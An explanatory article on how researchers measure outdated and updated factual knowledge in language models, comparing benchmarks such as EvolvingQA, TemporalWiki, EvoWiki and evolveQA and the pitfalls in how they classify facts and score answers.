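# Measuring Stale and Updated Knowledge in Question Answering

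## What does it mean for a model's answer to be out of date?

A language model learns facts from its training text, and some of those facts change after training ends. Researchers who study stale and updated knowledge want to know which of the facts a model learned are still current, which are out of date, and what happens to both kinds when developers train the model further on newer text. They usually ask the model short factual questions and compare its answers with reference answers from a known date.

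In the February 2023 copy of English Wikipedia, the article on Alaska listed the state as 16th in the world by size if it were an independent country. In the March 2023 copy, the rank was 17th. *Carpe Diem* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) uses this change as an example for its EvolvingQA benchmark, a set of test questions with scoring rules for models that keep training on newer text. The question about Alaska's rank has an outdated answer, 16th, and an updated answer, 17th.

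Suppose a tester asks a model that question, using the March copy as the reference. If the model answers "17th", it has probably seen the newer text, though a lucky guess would look the same. If it answers "16th", it evidently learned the older version and has not replaced it. "12th" matches neither copy, so it gives no sign that the model ever learned the fact. "I don't know" avoids a false claim but doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or declines out of trained habit. A score that counts only "17th" as correct treats the other three answers the same, even though a model that answers "16th" needs an old fact replaced and one that answers "12th" needs to be taught the fact.

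The reference answer can change too. The Alaska article now gives 18th, so a model with recent training data that answered "18th" would be marked wrong against both 2023 copies. Alaska has not changed size. Its total area of about 1.72 million square kilometres falls between Libya's and Iran's, which would make it 17th on the usual count, so the edits probably reflect how editors did the counting. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022), who also compare monthly copies of Wikipedia in *TemporalWiki*, warn that an edit need not correspond to a change in the world. For a benchmark of this kind, "outdated" means only that an earlier copy of the source supports the answer and a later copy gives a different one.

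How to interpret an old answer also depends on when the model's training data end. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, matched model answers against dated records of who led, coached, chaired or owned what. In their example, A coached a team until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C from then on, and the question is asked in 2026. B is the newest answer that training data ending in 2022 could contain, but a model that answers B with data up to 2024 could have learned about C. Naming D, who never coached the team, counts as a fabrication, although a real coach's name would get the same label if it were missing from the records or spelled in a way the matching didn't recognise.

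Outdated answers are worded as fluently and confidently as correct ones, so a model's tone is little help in spotting them. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether existing methods for detecting errors or uncertainty could identify facts that had changed since training. Across six models, these methods scored between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

An answer can also rely on an old fact when the question has no obvious date in it. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) indirectly asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in manufacturing workers called for intervention. The model relied on older, less protective US thresholds, expressed no doubt, and did not mention that the European Union had adopted 15 µg/dL as its biological limit in February 2024.

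### Where the answer comes from

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts), with no document in front of it. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) measured it by giving a model only the question, a task they named closed-book question answering. In open-book question answering, the model also gets a text, supplied by the tester or retrieved by a search system. If that text contains the sentence about Alaska, the answer "17th" may show only that the model can read it. A closed-book answer has to come from the weights or from a guess.

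A model can fail to state a fact that was in its training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat models of several sizes, and every one became much more accurate when the prompt included an answer passage from its own pretraining data, though larger models gained relatively less. A closed-book test therefore measures only what a model can state, not everything its training data contained.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. Pęzik and colleagues explain that cutoffs persist because further training of a large model is costly and risks damaging what it already does well, so major updates are rare and each release stays fixed until the next. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) gives a "reliable" cutoff, the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The four models on that page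 had cutoffs ranging from February 2025 to June 2026. Two Anthropic customers could therefore ask the same question on the same day and get answers from models whose cutoffs are sixteen months apart.

The stated date is also only approximate. Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, distinguish the reported cutoff from the effective cutoff, which is the date that a model's knowledge of a particular source actually reflects. They estimated it by finding which dated version of the source the model predicted best, and for many models it lay far from the reported date, partly because web crawls are full of older pages. Pęzik and colleagues took another route and asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scoring each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Anthropic's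 stated cutoff was January 2025, which fits the second drop but gives no hint of the first. (Refusals rose at both points, so part of each drop may be trained caution.)

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) gave early evidence that models do worse as their training data ages. Models whose training text ended in September 2017 had 6% to 16% higher perplexity (a measure of error in predicting the next word) on articles from 2018 and 2019 than models of the same size whose training text reached into those years, and the gap widened with time. On 438 closed-book questions about who held which government post in 2019, accuracy fell as the training data got older. But on questions about 2009 news with the article supplied, a model with data to the end of 2008 did as well as one with data to the end of 2009.

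### Updating a model, and what it forgets

The obvious remedy is to train on newer text. Training a new model from scratch is very expensive, so developers and researchers often use continual pretraining, further training of an existing model on newer text. A convenient way to find that text is to compare two snapshots of a source, which are copies made on different dates, and keep only what is new or different. When Jang and colleagues compared English Wikipedia in August and September 2021, they found about 347 million tokens (word pieces) of new or different text, against 4.6 billion in the whole encyclopedia. Training on the differences alone took about a twelfth as much computation as training on the full copy, and the resulting models predicted text about as well or better.

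The main risk of training a model on new text, according to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026), is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge. The model uses the same weights for old and new facts, and each training step adjusts them to fit the new text better. Unless training repeats some of the old text, nothing moves the weights back toward fitting it. Researchers describe this as a trade-off between stability, the ability to retain what the model has learned, and plasticity, the ability to learn something new.

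Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, give formulas for both in the setting that most work on continual learning uses. A model learns tasks 1 to $T$ in order, and $a_{t,i}$ is its score on task $i$ after training up to task $t$. Stability is the average change on old tasks between the moment the model learned them and the end of the sequence:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,i}-a_{i,i}\right)$$

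(BWT stands for backward transfer.) Plasticity is the average gain on a task from training on it:

$$\mathrm{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(a_{i,i}-a_{i-1,i}\right)$$

If a model scores 80 on task 1 and then 55 after learning task 2, its backward transfer is −25. If its score on task 2 went from 10 to 70, its plasticity is 60. But a negative backward transfer does not prove that the information has left the weights. When these researchers froze the model's internal features and trained a new classifier on top, the classifier recovered much of the lost performance on old tasks.

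More recent experiments on realistic data have found less forgetting than this literature suggests. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued the training of six open models on web pages collected after each model's cutoff. Five of the six improved on questions about news from after the cutoff, and five improved on questions about news from before it. The researchers attribute this to overlap in the data, since only 30–40% of the web addresses in a fresh crawl are new. The net gains hide many changes in individual answers. On true/false questions about later news, OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 25.3% of questions and from right to wrong on 13.1%, for a net gain of 12.2 points. Some of these changes are presumably guesses, since a coin flip gets half of such questions right.

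World knowledge fits the task-sequence setting badly for a more basic reason. In the standard version of that setting, the possible answers to different tasks do not overlap, so nothing in task 2 can make an answer to task 1 false, and any drop in accuracy on an old task is a loss. In the Alaska example, a model that answers "16th" in February and "17th" after training on the March text goes from right to wrong on the February question. Backward transfer penalises this change, even though it is the behaviour we want. A model that kept answering "16th" would score zero, which counts as no forgetting.

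Some forgetting is desirable, and a useful measurement has to separate it from unwanted forgetting. Kim, Yoon and colleagues use the US presidency as an example. A model that learned in 2017 that Donald Trump was president needed to replace that answer with Joe Biden in 2021. Since January 2025, Trump has been the correct answer again.

### Two models with the same score

Benchmarks such as EvolvingQA compare facts at two dates and sort them into three groups. An unchanged fact has the same answer at both dates. A new fact was absent at the earlier date and contradicts nothing known then. An edited fact has a later answer that replaces the earlier one. The invented numbers below show why the sorting matters. Each model answers 300 questions, 100 from each group.

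| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged facts: correct | 84 | 35 |
| New facts: correct | 21 | 43 |
| Edited facts: updated answer | 15 | 42 |
| **All questions: correct** | **120 (40%)** | **120 (40%)** |
| Edited facts: outdated answer | 71 | 6 |

Model A looks like a model that nobody has updated. It does well on facts that stayed the same and repeats the old answer to 71 of the 100 edited questions. Its 21 correct answers on new facts are less surprising than they seem, because some questions can be answered from their wording. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that their model could answer a question about a railway station in Niimi without any newer text, since the answer was "Niimi station". Model B has learned much more from the newer text but has lost most of its older knowledge. A developer who saw only the 40% figure could not tell that model A needs newer training text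 while model B needs some of the old text mixed back in.

The last row adds information that the updated answers alone don't provide. Imagine a third model that also gives 15 updated answers but only 4 outdated ones. It ties with model A on edited facts by the usual count, but model A has an old version of most of these facts, while the third model mostly doesn't have them at all. Researchers therefore score each edited question against both the updated and the outdated answer, and hope that accuracy on the outdated one will fall.

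### Deciding whether an answer matches

To fill in such a table, a tester needs a rule for comparing the model's words with the reference. Kim, Yoon and colleagues use two in EvolvingQA, and they lowercase both texts and remove the punctuation before applying either one.

Exact match gives 1 if the two texts are identical after normalization and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "Joe Biden", the answer "joe biden." scores 1 and "President Joe Biden" scores 0.

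Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For "President Joe Biden" against "Joe Biden", $P = 2/3$ and $R = 1$, so the score is 0.8.

Exact match and token F1 compare words rather than meanings, so both can misjudge answers about edited facts. Exact match rejects "seventeenth" when the reference is "17th". Token F1 can give partial credit to an outdated answer. If the updated answer is "June 2023" and the model answers "June 2022", it scores 0.5 because half the words match. Pęzik and colleagues instead had a second language model rate each answer against the reference. On 500 questions, its ratings agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is full agreement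 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Some answers need this kind of judge, such as "formerly 16th, now 17th", which gets the Alaska history right but scores zero on exact match and 0.4 on token F1 against both the old and the new answer.

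## How do benchmarks sort facts into unchanged, new and edited?

To classify a fact, a researcher picks a subject and a relation, such as the United States and its head of government, and looks up the answer in an earlier source and a later one. The fact is unchanged if the two answers agree, edited if they differ, and new if only the later source has an answer.

| Earlier date | Later date | Class | Example |
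|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | Unchanged | Albert Einstein's date of birth |
| No answer | Y | New | ChatGPT's launch date |
| X | Y | Edited | US head of government (Donald Trump, then Joe Biden) |
| X | No answer | Removed | The team of a player who has since retired |

*WikiFactDiff* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2024) compares copies of Wikidata from January 2021 and February 2023. Wikidata, a structured database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "France, capital, Paris". Between the two copies, 327,688 subject-relation pairs changed. In 88% of them, the later copy had an answer where the earlier one had none. Only 10% were simple replacements of one answer with another, and under 1% were removals. Question-answering benchmarks mostly leave out removals, presumably because the question no longer has a correct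 answer.

Those proportions depend on how complete Wikidata was in 2021. For 155,105 of the pairs, the subject already existed then and only the relation was missing. Ammar Khodja and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee these facts are new, since Wikidata may not yet have recorded an older fact, such as the population of a little-known village. For the 132,857 pairs about new subjects, they required a creation date after January 2021, which is a much stronger test.

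### Four schemes

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, compared bodies of text instead of databases. Their earlier text was the training data of T5, a language model from Google: a web crawl from April 2019, called C4, and a copy of Wikipedia from May 2020. Their later text was 221,779 news articles published between May 2020 and April 2021. They defined three kinds of knowledge and built test sets of fill-in-the-blank sentences for each:

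- Time-invariant knowledge is in the old text and cannot conflict with the new text. The test set, InvariantLAMA, has 17,474 items.
- Updated knowledge has an answer in both texts, and the answers conflict. UpdatedLAMA has 924 items.
- New knowledge is only in the new text. NewLAMA has 797 items, and a larger set with looser checks, NewLAMA-Easy, has 11,177.

To build UpdatedLAMA and NewLAMA, annotators took questions answered in recent news articles and searched C4 for answers. If they found a different answer, they classed the fact as updated. If they found none, they classed it as new, and if they found the same answer, they discarded the item. They applied the general rule by hand, and neither set reaches a thousand items because this takes so much work.

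The search covered C4 but not the May 2020 copy of Wikipedia that T5 was also trained on, so it could miss answers the model had already seen. One published example of updated knowledge is the prime minister of England, which changes from Theresa May to Boris Johnson. Johnson took office in July 2019, so the Wikipedia copy already listed him. Another is the number of Champions League titles the footballer Gareth Bale won with Real Madrid, which changes from 3 to 4. Bale won the fourth in May 2018, almost a year before the crawl. The model had probably seen both "updated" answers in training. Because a large body of text contains pages of many ages, a conflict between old and new text is weaker evidence of a change than a conflict between two dated records.

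"Time-invariant" is also a stronger claim than "unchanged". An unchanged fact did not change between two dates, while a time-invariant fact is not supposed to change at all. The researchers picked 28 relation types that they judged time-invariant, such as birthplace and native language, and excluded sentences like "[X] works for [Y]". But their list also includes "[X] is located in [Y]", and the province a place belongs to can change. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged 52 of its 63 provinces into 23 new ones, which moved the rural commune of Ngọc Long from Hà Giang province to Tuyên Quang. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) is a benchmark built from that reform.

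The sets also differ in the length and type of their answers. Answers in InvariantLAMA average 1.3 tokens and 54% are geographical, compared with 9.4 tokens and 61% people in UpdatedLAMA. A model may therefore score higher on InvariantLAMA just because it predicts short place names more accurately than long personal names. Comparing each set's score before and after an update is safer than comparing the sets with each other.

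A year later, in TemporalWiki, Jang and colleagues replaced the annotators with an automatic comparison of monthly Wikidata copies. The procedure takes each fact in the later copy and asks three things in order:

1. Did the earlier copy contain the subject? If not, the fact is changed.
2. Did the subject have this relation? If not, the fact is changed.
3. Did the relation have this object? If so, the fact is unchanged, and otherwise it is changed.

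Anyone can rerun this procedure every month. For August and September 2021, it produced 1,209,272 changed facts. The researchers kept only facts whose object appears in the matching Wikipedia text and removed those with long or repetitive answers, which left 1,776 changed and 6,935 unchanged facts. The final sets for four pairs of months each have between 1,358 and 1,982 changed facts and roughly 7,000 unchanged ones.

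All but one of the possible outcomes label a fact "changed", so new and edited facts end up in the same set. One published example is the new fact that the Italian actor Carlo Alighiero died in Rome, since he had no place of death before September 2021. Another is the edited fact that the basketball player Mario Chalmers signed with Indios de Mayagüez, after playing for other teams. If a model gets Chalmers's team wrong, a tester cannot tell whether it is repeating an old team, because the test set does not keep the old team.

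EvolvingQA puts unchanged, new and edited facts in separate sets. Kim and colleagues built the unchanged set of 49,504 questions from Wikipedia articles that did not change between February and August 2023, and they reuse it every month. Each month also has its own new set, of 29,680 to 38,584 questions, and a much smaller edited set, which ranges from 1,672 questions in July to 8,462 in August. For each edited question, a language model extracts the old and new answers from the two versions of the article.

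"New" means new to Wikipedia. Before the 2022 French presidential election, Emmanuel Macron promised to scrap the television licence fee if re-elected. An editor added this to Wikipedia about a year later, so the March 2023 set includes a question about who made the proposal. The model trained only to February 2023 answered it correctly, perhaps because its training data included other text about Macron, or because it guessed from the wording, as with Niimi station. The unchanged set is probably biased too, since articles that go six months without an edit tend to be about obscure things.

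*EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares facts at three dates instead of two: September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024. The middle date stands for the model's knowledge cutoff. Facts that stay the same at all three dates are stable (3,819 questions), facts that existed at the first date and changed by either later date are evolved (3,491), and facts that appear only at the last date are uncharted (2,954). The classes are meant to describe what a particular model could have known, which is an improvement on comparing two arbitrary months.

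The rule does not quite achieve this. A fact that changed in early 2022 counts as evolved, even though a model with training data up to January 2024 had almost two years of text containing the current answer. A fact that first appeared in 2022 and has not changed since fits none of the three classes.

### Unchanged facts and old answers

The benchmarks differ most in whether they include unchanged facts for comparison and whether they score the old answer as well as the current one. Two newer benchmarks do both. ViAdminShift stores the answer from before the reform for most of its questions. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, built evolveQA from dated announcements about Amazon's cloud service AWS and Microsoft's Azure, and from the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. They added a control set of questions about unchanged facts in the same areas.

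| Benchmark | Unchanged facts | New facts | Edited facts | Old answer scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, 2021 benchmark | 17,474 | 797, plus 11,177 easier ones | 924 | No, though annotators recorded it |
| Jang and colleagues, TemporalWiki | About 7,000 per pair of months | Mixed with edited | 1,358–1,982 per pair of months, including new | No |
| Kim and colleagues, EvolvingQA | 49,504 | 29,680–38,584 a month | 1,672–8,462 a month | Yes, separately |
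| Tang and colleagues, EvoWiki | 3,819 | 2,954 | 3,491 | Yes, combined with the current answer |
| Nakshatri and colleagues, evolveQA | 1,032–1,220, depending on cutoff | None | 717–922, depending on cutoff | Yes, separately |
| Phan and Nguyen, ViAdminShift | About 2,800 | None | About 5,000 | Yes, separately |

Tang and colleagues report one accuracy that counts only the latest answer and another that also accepts outdated ones. Without any supplied text, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.96% on simple evolved questions by the first measure and 24.61% by the second. Readers have to subtract one from the other to find that the model gave an outdated answer to about 18% of the questions.

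Few benchmarks have both features so far. Phan and Nguyen compared ten earlier resources on these two points and found that only EvolvingQA and evolveQA clearly had both.

The Azure part of evolveQA shows why a benchmark needs unchanged control questions. On changed facts, Llama 4 Scout answered 18.7% of the questions correctly and the older, smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered 17.6%, so the models look about equally good. (The question sets differ slightly because each model's questions stop at its own cutoff.) On the unchanged control questions, however, Scout scored 31.6% and Llama 3.1 8B only 16.9%. So Scout knows more about Azure, and its low score on changed facts is at least partly due to the change, while the 8B model seems to know little about Azure whether or not the facts changed.

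For Llama 3.1 8B, 34.6% of answers on changed facts were outdated, twice as many as were current. The model still did about as well on changed facts as on unchanged ones, so if nobody had scored outdated answers, the changes would seem to have had no effect. It evidently learned quite a lot about the services that changed, but much of it is old. Comparing its accuracy with the control set doesn't reveal this because the control questions are about different facts, which were apparently harder for this model.

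An unchanged fact works best as a control when it involves the same kind of question about the same kind of thing as the changed fact, and differs only in whether the answer changed. ViAdminShift gets close to this because a single law changed some units and left others alone. Phan and Nguyen cross two conditions, whether a place's province changed and whether the place itself did. Ngọc Long kept its name but changed province, while Mù Cả, a commune in Lai Châu, kept both. If a model gets Mù Cả right but gives the old province for Ngọc Long, the cause probably isn't the wording of the question or a general ignorance of Vietnamese geography. The weakness of the design is that the reform left few places unchanged. Only 127 of the 10,566 rows that link old communes and wards to new ones are in the unchanged class, so the researchers used all the controls they had.

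### Changes that replace and changes that add

In the edited facts described so far, the later answer replaces the earlier one, but many real changes don't replace the earlier answer. Nakshatri and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions about Amazon Kendra, a search service for company documents.

One question is how many AWS regions support Kendra. Successive announcements give 4, then 5, then 7, and each number makes the previous one false, so the change is superseding. The other question is how Kendra gets the information it needs to show each user only the documents they are allowed to see. The announcements mention secure search tokens, a store of users and groups within Kendra, and an identity store in AWS's single sign-on service. This change is additive because the later answers add to the earlier ones, which remain valid.

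If a test stores "secure search tokens" as the outdated answer, it will count a model as stale for giving a true answer. If it accepts any of the valid answers, the question becomes easier, because a model with old training data can get it right. Either way, additive questions make staleness harder to measure. To see how much, Nakshatri and colleagues separately scored the superseding questions, which they identified as those whose multiple-choice version includes a formerly correct answer. On the AWS multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1-mini fell from 62.8% on the whole set to 47.8% on this part. Some of that drop comes from the selection itself, since a formerly correct option is more likely to mislead a model than an invented one. Without options, the effect varied a lot between models. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 22.9% to 17.5%, but Claude 3 Haiku stayed at 15.9% and Llama 3.1 8B rose slightly.

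The simple table at the start of this section assumes one answer per date. To handle several, let $A_0$ be the set of correct answers at the earlier date and $A_1$ the set at the later date. Then every answer falls into one of three groups:

$$\text{kept} = A_0 \cap A_1, \qquad \text{added} = A_1 \setminus A_0, \qquad \text{dropped} = A_0 \setminus A_1.$$

If there was already at least one answer, a change is additive when it adds answers without dropping any, and superseding when it adds some and drops others. For a relation that allows only one answer at a time, such as a country's population or head of state, any change replaces one answer with another, so the simple table is correct. Ammar Khodja and colleagues call such relations temporal functional. Other relations need the longer version.

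TemporalWiki's rule can mislead when a relation has more than one correct object. For example, one of its published changed facts is that the book *Out of Shadows* has Spanish as a language, because someone translated it. Suppose the earlier Wikidata copy listed only English. The rule labels Spanish as changed because the subject and relation already existed but Spanish was not among the objects. It labels English as unchanged because English is in both copies. Each label is reasonable on its own, but a tester who reads "changed" as "replaced" will wrongly conclude that English is out of date.

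The scoring has a related problem. TemporalWiki gives the model the subject and relation and measures how well it predicts the object. When a prompt has $k$ correct answers, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so their average is at most $1/k$. A model that gave English a probability of 0.9 and then learned about the translation might reasonably move to 0.5 for each language, which would look like forgetting on the unchanged item. The test will rarely include both items, because TemporalWiki sampled only 0.1% of the unchanged facts, but the same thing happens when it includes only the English one.

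TemporalWiki can classify a fact as unchanged even though a newer one has replaced it. Its rule compares only subject, relation and object, but Wikidata editors often keep an old fact and add an end date to it. For example, Elizabeth II's entry as Head of the Commonwealth has a start date of 6 February 1952 and an end date of 8 September 2022. Copies of Wikidata from before and after her death both contain the fact, so the rule would classify it as unchanged.

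The remedy is to label every object in the group and use the dates. Ammar Khodja and colleagues do this for Cristiano Ronaldo's teams: the Portuguese national team is static, Juventus is obsolete and Al-Nassr is new. "Portugal" is a correct answer at both dates, but a test that stores only Juventus and Al-Nassr would mark it wrong. Their category for plain replacements requires a group to contain only one new and one obsolete object, so Ronaldo's transfer doesn't qualify because his group also includes the national team.

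The Wikidata changes included 32,875 plain replacements and only 1,533 additive changes, in which a new object joined one that stayed valid. The second count may be too low, because groups were discarded when the nature of the change was unclear, and groups with several objects are probably the likeliest to be unclear. Most additive changes also occur outside Wikidata. For example, product announcements like those in evolveQA often add features.

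Start dates help identify updated facts only if the relation allows one answer at a time. *AKEW* (2024), a benchmark for methods that edit single facts in a model, groups facts from one copy of Wikidata by subject and relation. It then compares the object with the latest start date to the one that started last before a chosen date in 2021, and counts the fact as updated if they differ. This works well for a prime minister. But if an orchestra hires a second flautist, the rule would treat the first as replaced, unless the choice of relations excludes such cases.

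Questions with long lists of answers are even harder to mark, and Nakshatri and colleagues removed them. To mark an answer to "In which regions are EC2 R6i instances available?" (EC2 is Amazon's service for renting computers), they would have needed a complete record of AWS's announcements, which they did not have. Tang and colleagues kept relations with several objects and accept any of the listed ones. For example, the latest answers for Ashley Neal's occupation are "driving instructor" and "YouTuber", and the outdated one is "association football player".

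### Corrections, late edits and fixed years

In the Neal example, the database entry probably changed between 2021 and 2024 without any change in his job. He was 46 at the time of the first snapshot and had almost certainly stopped playing professional football long before.

Kim and colleagues distinguish three kinds of Wikipedia edit: news, additions or corrections to older information, and grammar fixes. They try to filter out the grammar fixes but keep corrections, reasoning that a model that learned an error should also unlearn it. This makes sense for training a model but causes confusion when measuring staleness, because the old answer in a correction was never true. A model that repeats it has learned a mistake, and fresher training data might not have helped if the mistake is still on other websites.

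A fact labeled as edited can have wrong old and new answers. One published UpdatedLAMA item asks who has the most passing yards in the NFL, and gives Brady Quinn as the old answer and Jalen Guyton as the new one. Neither has ever held that record, and Guyton isn't a quarterback. The item may come from an article about a narrower statistic that the question left out.

Wikipedia editors can also be slow to record a change. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the Wikipedia article gave Azerbaijan's rank on the United Nations' Human Development Index as 88th in February 2023 and 91st in March. The UN had published the new rank in September 2022, so a model trained on news up to the end of 2022 could have learned the "updated" answer two months before it appeared in Wikipedia. The delay doesn't make the test item wrong, but the edit date is a poor guide to when the answer became available to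 a model.

Dated records partly distinguish changes in the world from corrections. If a fact has an end date between the two snapshots, the world changed. If editors deleted the fact or marked it as deprecated, they were probably correcting it. Ammar Khodja and colleagues removed deprecated facts and used start and end dates to help sort the rest. Researchers who compare two versions of an article have only the text, so a change from "16th" to "17th" looks the same whether a country grew or someone corrected an earlier count.

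With an official decree, there is even less doubt about what changed. In Vietnam's reform, published tables list which old commune or ward became which new one, and when. But the reform split each of 441 old wards and communes among two or more new units, so the question "what is this ward called now?" has no single updated answer for them. In those cases, Phan and Nguyen ask only for the new province.

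The class can also depend on how a question is worded. In their 2021 paper, Jang and colleagues treat "Cristiano Ronaldo played for ___ in 2010" as time-invariant, since nothing that happens later will change the answer. A question about which team he plays for, with no year given, would instead test an edited fact. The classes therefore apply to questions, including any time they specify or imply. This complicates scoring when a question leaves the time open and the old answer is still a fair reply.

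## How are the questions and their two answers made?

A language model writes the questions in EvolvingQA. Kim and colleagues wanted a test they could extend every month at low cost, so they designed a procedure that needs no human annotators. The choice of question writer affects a benchmark's results, because whether an answer can go out of date depends partly on how the question is worded.

### One question, step by step

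Kim and colleagues took monthly copies of English Wikipedia from February to August 2023 and compared each one with the next using difflib, a Python tool that marks the differences between two texts. In one such change, Azerbaijan's rank on the Human Development Index went from 88th to 91st. Between February and March, 337,868 articles changed. The researchers kept only the 61,176 with more than 500 characters of changed text. The changed passages serve both as training text for the model and as source material for questions.

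The 500-character rule removes articles with trivial edits, but it can also remove articles with useful edits. The change from 88th to 91st is only four characters long. The edited questions seem to come from the same 61,176 articles, so the Azerbaijan sentence qualified only because editors changed a lot of other text in the article that month. If they had updated only the rank, the rule would have excluded one of the cleanest kinds of edited fact.

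Next, a program that recognises names, places, dates and numbers lists the entities in each version of the passage. For Azerbaijan, the lists are "Azerbaijan, 88th" for February and "Azerbaijan, 91st" for March. The answers have to come from these lists, which keeps them short and easy to score. The training method blanks out these same entities and has the model fill them in, so if the model later fails on "91st", it is not because the training skipped that word. However, the test misses changes that don't swap one entity for another, such as a court making a legal practice illegal.

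GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, then gets both versions of the passage, labelled by month, and both lists. It is instructed to reply "no factual update" if the facts are the same, and otherwise to write one short question with two answers, one for each month. For Azerbaijan, it should produce something like "What is Azerbaijan's rank on the Human Development Index?", with the answers 88th and 91st.

The prompt also includes one worked example, with the question "What is the ranking of Alaska if it was an independent nation?", which doesn't mention size. The prompt gives GPT-3.5 the sentence about the 16th largest country, but the tested model gets only the question and could reasonably rank by population. Since GPT-3.5 is supposed to imitate the example, it probably leaves out necessary context in other questions too.

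The researchers then use GPT-3.5 again for two filters. The first removes pairs of answers that mean the same thing, such as "28" and "Twenty-Eight". In the second, GPT-3.5 receives the passage, the question and a proposed answer, and judges whether the answer is correct. In the published example, the question was which commuter rail system had been removed from "the list" in April 2023, and the proposed answer was the Greater Bandung Commuter. GPT-3.5 judged the answer false, so the researchers dropped the item. They also varied the order of the options, because models can favour an option for its position.

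The Azerbaijan question should pass both filters, since 88th and 91st are different and the March passage supports 91st. But the Alaska question would also pass, even though Alaska did not change size, because neither filter checks for a real change in the world. The commuter rail question has a similar problem. It asks about an edit to an article, not about railways, but GPT-3.5 was asked to check only the answer.

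For March, the procedure produced 7,293 edited questions. The August set has about five times as many edited questions as the July set, although the number of articles that passed the 500-character rule stayed between about 61,000 and 68,000 a month. The writing or filtering probably varied between months, since it is unlikely that so many more facts changed in August. This is a reason to be careful when comparing a model's scores on different months.

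### Comparing databases and searching the training data

Jang and colleagues built TemporalWiki without having a model write anything. They took the changed facts from their Wikidata comparison, then checked that Wikipedia, the model's training text, contained them. They kept a fact only if the Wikipedia article about its subject had changed that month and contained the fact's object. This left 2,329 of the 1.2 million changed facts from August and September 2021. Wikidata had about 93 million entries and English Wikipedia only 6.3 million articles, so most subjects had no article, which probably explains much of the loss.

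Three automatic rules then reduced the 2,329 facts to 1,776. The first removed facts in which the subject's name contained the object's name or vice versa, and the second removed facts whose object was longer than five words. The third limited how often the same subject, relation or object could appear. Overall, about one in 680 changed facts reached the test.

The object of every surviving fact appears in the article, but the article may not state the fact. "Rome" appears in the article on the actor Carlo Alighiero because he died there, but his place of death would also have passed if the article had said only that he worked there. *AKEW* used a stricter check, in which ChatGPT compared each fact with the Wikipedia summary and researchers then removed mismatches by hand. Tang and colleagues also use a stricter check, which requires the new object of an evolved fact to appear in the current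 article and not in the earlier version. This rules out objects that the article already mentioned.

A database can also record changes that nobody would ask about. One published "changed" fact is that *Shang-Chi and the Legend of the Ten Rings* is a film. It was released in early September 2021, and Wikidata has a separate category for films still in production, so an editor probably just moved it from that category to "film". Each test item is a subject, a relation and an object in a row, such as "Carlo Alighiero place of death Rome", rather than a question, and the score depends on how well the model predicts the object. Jang and colleagues considered using existing sentence templates, but more than half of the facts did not fit them.

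Jang and colleagues relied much more on people for their 2021 benchmark. A program generated questions from a recent news article, and a crowd worker chose one that asked about the most recent information and turned it into a fill-in-the-blank sentence. One of 11 hired experts then searched C4 to decide whether the fact was updated or new. The expert first checked whether C4 supported T5's own answer to the blank, and looked for another old answer only if it did not.

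This explains strange items such as the one about Gareth Bale's Champions League titles. An expert who found one old page with the number 3 had enough evidence to call the fact updated, even if other pages already gave 4. With new facts, an expert could miss an answer that was already in C4. One NewLAMA item asks which character Alicia Braga plays in the film *The New Mutants*. News outlets reported her casting in 2017, so C4 may well have contained the answer.

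Because these searches took so long, the researchers made the larger set, NewLAMA-Easy, without them. Crowd workers picked sentences with recent information, and a program translated them into German and back to vary the wording. In one resulting sentence, the American football player Allen Lazard has "a nuclear injury" instead of a core muscle injury; the German word *Kern* can mean both "core" and "nucleus".

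| | UpdatedLAMA and NewLAMA | TemporalWiki | EvolvingQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources compared | News articles and the C4 web crawl | Two copies of Wikidata | Two copies of Wikipedia |
| Writer of the item | A question generator and a crowd worker | None | GPT-3.5 |
| Source of the old answer | An expert's search of C4 | Not stored | The earlier article |
| Checker | Experts and three of the researchers | Automatic rules | GPT-3.5 |

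Searching C4 is the only method in the table that checks the tested model's original training data, so it gives the best evidence that the model could have learned the old answer. It is slow, and it only works when the training data are public, which they are not for most commercial models. TemporalWiki takes few resources to build, is repeatable and has no model-written errors, but it stores no old answers and its items don't look like what a user would type. EvolvingQA has natural questions, both answers and many more items, but its users have to trust that GPT-3.5 interpreted the text correctly.

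### How many edits record a changed fact?

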